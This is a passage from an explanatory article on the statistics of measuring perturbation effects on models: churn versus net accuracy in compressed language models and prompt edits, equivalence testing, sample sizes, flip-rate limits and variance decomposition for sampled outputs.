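Gains and losses partly cancelled here too. For Qwen2.5 7B, the mean absolute change was at least 9.7 points, so gains must have offset at least 3.1 points of losses. The single word differs from the pseudo-words mainly in how evenly gains and losses balance.

The amount of added text can't explain this, because one word lowered accuracy more than 10,000 tokens usually did. The required answer format explains more. Shimgekar and colleagues allowed the models only one token, so a model that began its reply with anything but the answer would be marked wrong. When the same seven models could answer freely, all still lost accuracy after a random word, but only two of the drops were significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.7 points instead of 13.2.

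Position also seems to matter. The pseudo-words came before the question, while the single word came after it, immediately before the answer. Shimgekar and colleagues varied the position only for toxic words. A mildly rude word at the end of the question cut Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by 35% of its original value, but the same kind of word at the start raised it by 2%. But strong profanity at the start lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by 20%, more than twice as much as at the end.

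Random words such as "banana" did more harm than polite ones such as "please" in six of the seven models. This may be because a polite word is a normal way to end a request.

The type of question also mattered. On GSM8K, six models scored slightly higher after a random word, though none of the increases was significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 82% to 53%. Averaging over the three datasets hides this contrast.

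Most of the seven models are small, but size alone is not a sufficient explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in points. Answer format is the best-supported explanation, because Shimgekar and colleagues changed it while keeping the models and the type of edit the same.

### Why opposite flips nearly balance

Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely saves memory, but it perturbs the weights and can change the model's answers even when the input stays the same. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues showed that compressed models can match the original's accuracy while many individual answers flip. Accuracy holds steady when about as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues explained this near balance through margins, the gaps between a model's scores for its top two answers.

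The model is right when the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer is positive. A small perturbation can flip the result only on questions where this lead is close to zero, and there are usually about as many of these just above zero as just below it.

A short calculation shows what follows from this. Suppose the leads near zero are evenly spread, with a share f of all questions per unit of lead. A fall of size d then flips every right answer with a lead smaller than d, which is a share fd of all questions. A rise of size d flips an equal share of wrong answers. If the changes do not depend on the lead, averaging over them gives

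net accuracy change ≈ f × mean change

churn ≈ f × mean absolute change

Level accuracy therefore has the same weakness as a near-zero mean change in the scores.

In a real test set, the leads are not perfectly evenly spread. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 3, which gives an accuracy of 74.8%, and the perturbation adds an independent, normally distributed change:

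| Mean change in the lead | Standard deviation of the change | Accuracy after | Net accuracy change (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73.6% | −1.1 | 8.3% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 74.5% | −0.3 | 4.2% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 68.2% | −6.5 | 10.2% |

In the first two rows, accuracy falls slightly because somewhat more questions lie just above zero than just below it. Halving the strength of the perturbation halves the churn but cuts the net loss of accuracy to about a quarter, so gains and losses cancel more completely under weaker perturbations. In the third row, a shift in the mean lowers accuracy by more than five further points but adds only about two points of churn.

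This could also explain why the prompt studies got different results. Pseudo-words before a question seem to raise some leads and lower others, while a stray word just before a one-token answer seems to do the same but also lower the leads on average. Neither study measured the leads, so this is an inference from the flips.

### Compressed models

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records of individual answers. The models had between 1.3 and 405 billion parameters. A question counted only if both models had received exactly the same prompt, so differences in wording cannot explain changed answers.

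The median churn was 12.0%, about 5.4 times the median absolute net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In a typical individual comparison, churn was 3.85 times the absolute net change, excluding comparisons where the net change was zero and the ratio is undefined.

In 128 of the 145 such cases, the two models still differed on which questions they got right. The median churn over all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions on one subject, 17.2% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17.2% from wrong to right. Singh notes that exact ties are more likely by chance in such a small test.

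Test size also affects the ratio of churn to net change. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the net number of flips typically grows only with the square root of the total. At 12% churn, a test of 100 questions has 12 flips and a median net change of about 2.3 points, for a ratio of 5. A test of 1,000 questions has 120 flips and a median net change of about 0.7 points, for a ratio of 16. The 5.4 figure therefore doesn't measure compression alone, and ratios from tests of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

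Singh's records come from two sources, community compressions of 2023-era models and more recent releases from a single vendor. Median churn was 13.7% for the community compressions and 4.8% for the vendor's releases, but the ratio of churn to net change was 5.2 in both. Both sources include only compressions that people chose to publish, so these figures may not hold for compression in general.

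Changes in individual answers can cancel out even more completely between two compressed versions of the same model. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods that use a sample of text to decide how to reduce the precision of a model's weights. He compressed Qwen2.5 7B to 4 bits per weight with both methods, using five different text samples, and tested the results on 1,000 GSM8K questions. Average accuracy was 74.28% with GPTQ and 73.70% with AWQ, which is 0.58 points lower.

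GPTQ was right and AWQ wrong on 9.12% of questions, and the reverse was true on 8.54%. Churn was therefore 17.66%, about 30 times the net change in accuracy. The two versions gave different answers on 28.7% of questions, so on about 11% they gave different wrong answers. Both were wrong on about 17% of questions, so their answers usually differed when both were wrong.

Singh tested eight combinations of model and task and chose this one as the clearest illustration. It is also the most extreme. The median ratio of churn to net change across the eight was 12.7. He attributes the higher ratios in this experiment to the similarity of the two compressed models, which lets opposite flips balance more closely. This fits the margin calculation, but averaging over five text samples also reduces the net change, so similarity may not be the only cause.

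The small net difference was also unstable. Changing only the text sample reversed which method scored higher in five of the eight combinations, including this one. A tester who used a single sample could have reported either method as better.

### When level accuracy is enough

Steady accuracy is enough when only the total number of errors matters. Suppose a company uses a model to sort a million survey responses by topic and publishes only the overall error rate. If all errors are equally serious, it doesn't matter which responses the model gets wrong. The test examples must also resemble the real responses, and there must be enough of them to measure the error rate reliably.

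Steady accuracy is not enough when someone depends on a particular answer. If a patient gets a wrong answer about a drug, another patient's better answer doesn't help them. Two people may also ask the same question in different words. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording and averaged 73.7% over all wordings. But it was right on every wording for only 58.5% of questions and on at least one for 85.7%, so for more than a quarter of the questions, whether it answered correctly depended on the wording.

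An update can replace old errors with more harmful ones without changing accuracy. Staff who know where a model usually fails can check those answers by hand. If the update fixes some of the old errors and introduces as many new ones elsewhere, nobody is checking the answers that are now wrong. Churn includes both right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes, so the right-to-wrong share has to be reported separately.

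Gains and losses can also fall on different groups. Suppose a test has 500 questions in English and 500 in Spanish. If a perturbation corrects 40 answers in English and introduces 40 errors in Spanish, overall accuracy does not change, but accuracy in Spanish drops by 8 points. Reporting accuracy by language would reveal this, but the tester has to know which groups to compare. Breaking accuracy down by group would not help with the flips that Zhang and colleagues found, which differed from model to model and did not depend on how ambiguous a question was.

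Tasks with several steps are another exception. Take ten tasks that each need two right answers. A model that gets both answers right in five tasks and both wrong in the other five has 50% accuracy and completes five tasks. If a perturbation changes the answers so that every task has one right and one wrong, accuracy is still 50%, but the model completes no tasks. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about software agents, for which one changed answer can trigger an irreversible action or affect later decisions.

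The two accuracies are enough to calculate the net change and the limits on churn, but calculating churn itself requires the result for each question before and after the change. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none of the publishers had released these results for the tasks their claim was about.

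## How much sampling does it take to show that a mean change is near zero?

A tester can only estimate μ, s² and the flip probability from a limited number of random draws. How far the estimated mean typically strays from the true one depends on the spread of the output change. With M independent draws,

standard error of the mean = s/√M

A tester therefore needs the variance to interpret the mean. Suppose two testers each make 100 draws and find a mean change of 0.02. If the first finds s = 0.1, the standard error is 0.01, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from 0.00 to 0.04. If the second finds s = 10, the standard error is 1, and the interval runs from −1.94 to 1.98. With a clean margin of 2, the second tester can't rule out an average loss of nearly the whole margin.

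In the linear running example, s = 1, so 100 draws give a standard error of 0.1 and an interval of about ±0.2. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes (1.96/0.05)², or about 1,540 draws. Each further halving of the interval takes four times as many draws.

When the noise is symmetric, running each pattern ε together with its reverse −ε takes fewer runs for the same precision, because the odd part of the change cancels within each pair and only the even part adds error. In the version with curvature −0.12 in every pixel, 50 such pairs estimate the mean change of −1.5 with a standard error of 0.003, compared with 0.1 for 100 independent draws.

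### Why "no significant change" is not enough

A standard significance test checks whether the estimated mean is further from zero than chance would explain. If it isn't, the tester may be tempted to report that the perturbation has no average effect. But the test may simply have had too few draws. If s = 1 and the true mean change is −0.15, the chance of missing it at the usual 5% level is:

| Draws | Chance of finding "no significant change" |
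|---|---|
| 25 | 88% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a non-significant result is taken as evidence of no change, a tester who wants to report no change can improve the odds by sampling less. This mistake is common in other fields. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

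### Testing against a tolerance

A finite sample can show that a mean change is smaller than a tolerance d, if the tester declares d before looking at the data, but it can't show that the change is exactly zero. Statisticians call d the equivalence margin, which is unrelated to a classifier's margin. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests (TOST), which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits to Schuirmann and Westlake and describes as the most common way to compare two drug formulations.

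The tester uses one test to try to reject a true mean of −d or lower and another to try to reject a true mean of +d or higher, and claims equivalence only if both succeed. With each test at the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% interval, 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, lies between −d and +d. The risk of a false claim is still at most 5%, because the true mean cannot be beyond both limits at once.

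Lakens points out that a significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. With s = 1 and a tolerance of ±0.1, they could look like this:

| Draws | Estimated mean | 90% interval | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | −0.14 to 0.18 | −0.18 to 0.22 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.06 | Not shown | Yes |
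| 2,500 | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 | −0.10 to −0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,500 | −0.15 | −0.18 to −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.11 | Yes | Not shown |

The first two rows have the same estimated mean, but only the second supports a claim that the mean change is near zero. In the third row, the change is real but too small to matter by the tester's standard.

If the true mean is zero, the number of draws that gives an 80% chance of passing is

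M ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × s²/d² ≈ 8.56 s²/d²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of failing on each side, or 20% in total. With s = 1 and d = 0.1, the test needs about 860 draws, and with d = 0.05 it needs about 3,430.

The tolerance should depend on how much a shift in the mean would change the probability that the label flips. In the linear running example, a mean change of −0.1 would raise the flip probability from 2.3% to 2.9%, and a change of −0.5 would raise it to 6.7%. Without such a basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that a study can rule out with adequate power given its resources. The tolerance then depends on the number of draws. With 100 draws, it would be 0.29, and a shift of −0.29 would nearly double the flip probability.

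### Sample sizes for right and wrong answers

The same test applies to the net accuracy change of a language model, with questions in place of draws. Each question's change is −1, 0 or +1, so its square is 1 if the answer flips and 0 otherwise. The mean squared change is therefore the churn. If the true net change is zero, the variance is equal to the churn too, and Singh puts it into the formula

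n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn/d²

His comparison of two compressed versions of Qwen2.5 7B had churn of 17.66%, so it needs 2,730 questions for a tolerance of 2 percentage points, but he ran 1,000. With 1,000 questions, a single comparison with this much churn cannot pass, because the 90% interval would be ±2.2 points even if the two scores were identical.

Singh says a sample of 2,730 gives an 80% chance of passing, but the chance is actually about 60%. His value of 0.842 gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, and both tests have to succeed. Lakens's formula accounts for this by using 1.282 instead, which raises the required sample to about 3,780.

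| Churn | Singh's formula, ±2 points | 80% chance of passing, ±2 points | 80% chance of passing, ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 742 | 1,028 | 4,111 |
| 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 10,277 |
| 17.66% | 2,730 | 3,781 | 15,124 |

All these figures assume that the true difference is exactly zero. If the two versions in Singh's example really differed by 1 point, it would take about 10,900 questions to show that they are within 2 points of each other.

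The number of questions needed depends on churn, and a harder test does not necessarily need more. At the typical churn in Singh's records, his formula gives 2,164 questions for MMLU but only 749 for GPQA, the harder test. A tester who treated the two runs as unrelated samples, instead of matching the answers question by question, would need about four times as many questions on average across his records.

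None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited had a tolerance declared in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards. However, when Singh applied a 2-point tolerance, ten of the 11 claims he could assess were based on enough questions. He estimated churn from his own records, since no publisher had reported it. Their tests could detect differences of half the tolerance or less, so those ten claims would also meet the stricter requirement.

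In his wider collection of public records, however, the data neither established equivalence within 2 points nor showed a significant difference for 69% of the community compressions and 78% of the vendor's releases. Many of these comparisons cover a single subject with few questions.

### When no draw flips the label

A mean change within tolerance leaves the flip probability open, so the tester has to estimate that separately. Often no draw flips the label at all. If the true flip probability is p, the chance of M clean draws in a row is (1 − p)^M. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p, which gives the exact 95% upper limit:

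upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/M) ≈ 3/M

The 3 is ln 20, rounded. After 2,000 draws without a label flip, the flip probability could still be as high as 0.15%. Sutton and colleagues tried 2,000 random perturbations per image, so this limit applies to every image whose label never changed.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) does the same arithmetic for harmful outputs from language models. If a model produces a harmful output on 0.1% of prompts, a test of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than in any of the eight test suites the paper reviews.

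The limit applies to whatever the tester sampled. If 2,000 images each get one draw and none flips, the limit on the average flip probability over images is 0.15%. One image in 1,000 could still flip on every draw.

A small test can also miss higher failure rates. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero after a few runs of each prompt and stabilized only after many more. It concludes that small samples underestimate the risk. Strictly, the observed failure rate is correct on average at any sample size, but in a small sample it is usually zero. At a true failure rate of 5.5%, five runs will produce no failures 75% of the time.

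### What a stable flip rate costs

When some draws flip the label, the standard error of the observed flip rate is √(p(1 − p)/M), where p is the flip probability and M is the number of draws. It does not depend on the number of pixels. Han and colleagues nevertheless found that their estimates took about 10,000 draws per image to settle. With that many draws, the standard error is at most 0.5 percentage points, and for a flip probability of 2.3% it is 0.15 points.

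On an ordinary processor, 10,000 draws for each of 50 images took an hour and 41 minutes. At that speed, the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take two weeks. Han and colleagues tested their vision transformers on only 100 images to keep the running time reasonable.

Some tests need only 1,000 draws. The standard error of the estimated flip probability is then at most 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to tell an image that flips on 2% of draws from one that flips on 30%. When flips are rare, even 10,000 draws give an imprecise estimate. At a flip probability of 0.1%, they produce about ten flips on average, and the standard error is about a third of that probability.

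### When rare, large changes dominate the variance

The standard error of the mean is calculated from an estimate of s, which can be badly wrong. In an earlier example, the change was +100 or −100, each with a chance of 0.00005, and otherwise zero, so the true variance is 1. A tester who makes 1,000 draws will see no change about 90% of the time and will estimate the variance as zero. If one large change turns up, the estimate is 10, and no possible result from 1,000 draws is close to the true variance.

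The number of samples needed to estimate the variance accurately depends on the kurtosis k, which is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by s⁴. With M samples, the standard error of the estimate is roughly √((k − 1)/M) times the true variance.

| Distribution of the change | Kurtosis | Draws for a 10% standard error in the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 200 |
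| Running example with curvatures +400 and −400 | 9 | 800 |
| +100 or −100, each with chance 0.00005, otherwise 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

This also undermines the equivalence test. If all 1,000 draws show no change, the estimated standard error is zero, and the mean passes the test at any tolerance. Checking the sample kurtosis doesn't help, because it is computed from the same draws that missed the large changes. Text edits may be especially prone to this problem if a few unusual edits cause most of the output change.

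One safeguard is to record a probability as well as the margin. On a given input, the change in a probability has a range of at most 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for the mean without an estimate of the variance. About 740 draws are enough for a 95% interval of ±0.05.

### Averaging squared means over many inputs

To stop inputs with opposite shifts from cancelling, a tester might square each input's estimated mean, written μ̂, and average the squares. This adds the sampling error to the result:

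E[μ̂²] = μ² + s²/M

With ten draws per input and s = 1, the average square will be about 0.1 even if every true mean is zero. Its square root is 0.32, which looks like a sizeable typical shift. The tester can remove this excess by subtracting each input's estimated s²/M before averaging. Some corrected values will be negative, and they must stay in the average because rounding them up to zero would bring back part of the excess. Alternatively, the tester can split each input's draws in half and multiply the two estimated means. Their errors are independent, so the product equals the squared true mean on average.

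When a tester splits the total variance into between-input and within-input parts, the same excess inflates the between-input part. A model can then seem to have consistent shifts that differ from input to input when the differences are only sampling noise.

### Models that sample their answers

When a language model samples its answers, the output Y for one question varies both between perturbations and between runs of the same perturbation. The law of total variance separates the two:

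Var(Y) = Var(average output for each perturbation) + average of Var(output between runs of the same perturbation)

The first part is v_P and the second is v_R. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* makes a similar split between questions and runs, which also holds for the difference between two models' scores.

With one run per perturbation, a tester can't tell variation caused by the perturbations from the model's own randomness. Suppose one model always gets a question right under half of the wordings and always gets it wrong under the other half. Another model answers at random on every wording and is right half the time. With single runs, both models will be right on about half of the wordings. If the tester runs each wording twice, the two answers will always agree for the first model but only half the time for the second.

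Romanou and colleagues report that harmless edits can account for up to half of the variance in a model's answers, but that share includes v_R. For Claude Opus 4.5, v_R probably adds little to the share, because they ran the model at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove random sampling.

To separate the parts, the tester draws J perturbations of the question and runs each one R times, with R at least 2:

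1. For each perturbation, calculate the sample variance of its R outputs. The average of these variances estimates v_R.
2. Calculate the sample variance of the J average outputs. This estimates v_P + v_R/R.
3. Subtract the estimate of v_R, divided by R, to get v_P.

The standard error of the overall average is √(v_P/J + v_R/(JR)). For a question with v_P = 0.05 and v_R = 0.20, 100 runs could be divided like this:

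| Perturbations | Runs of each | Standard error | Can the tester separate v_P from v_R? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.050 | No |
| 50 | 2 | 0.055 | Yes |
| 20 | 5 | 0.067 | Yes |

New perturbations improve the precision of the average more than repeated runs do, but running each perturbation twice reduces precision only slightly and makes it possible to separate the two variances. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. For a fixed number of runs, one run per problem gave the most precise average, and the main reason to repeat runs was to measure the two variances.

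That study also shows that treating every run as an independent draw gives intervals of the wrong width. For predicting performance on new problems, the interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been, because five runs of one problem provide less information than one run each of five problems. For performance on the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as necessary.

The clean prompt needs repeated runs too. Each output change is measured from the clean result, so an error in the clean average shifts every change by the same amount. If the model answers the clean question correctly half the time, a single clean run adds a standard error of 0.5, which more perturbations won't reduce.

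More sampling cannot remove the effect of choices that stay fixed throughout a test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the model, the temperature and the scoring method among these choices and recommends reporting how much the result depends on them. For example, when Singh switched from one standard rule for extracting the final answer to another, measured accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same model-generated text.

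### What to report

A reader can check a claim of "no change" if the tester reports the following:

1. The perturbation distribution and the noise level, preferably with results at several levels. Levene and Harris raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and found that error often grew slowly at first and then rapidly, so a single low level can give a misleading picture.
2. The output, the clean margin of each input, and any fixed settings that affect the score.
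3. The mean change and standard deviation for each input, with the number of draws. Averages over inputs come after these figures and do not replace them.
4. The tolerance, declared in advance, and the 90% interval for the mean.
5. The flip rate with a 95% interval, or the upper limit of 3/M if no draw flipped the label.
6. The largest single change, and for models that sample their answers, the separate estimates of v_P and v_R.

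For the linear running example, a typical report would list 10,000 draws of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 in each pixel, a clean margin of 2, and a tolerance of ±0.1. It would then give a mean change of about 0.00 (90% interval ±0.02), a standard deviation of about 1.00, a flip rate of about 2.3% (95% interval 2.0% to 2.6%), and a largest change close to 4.
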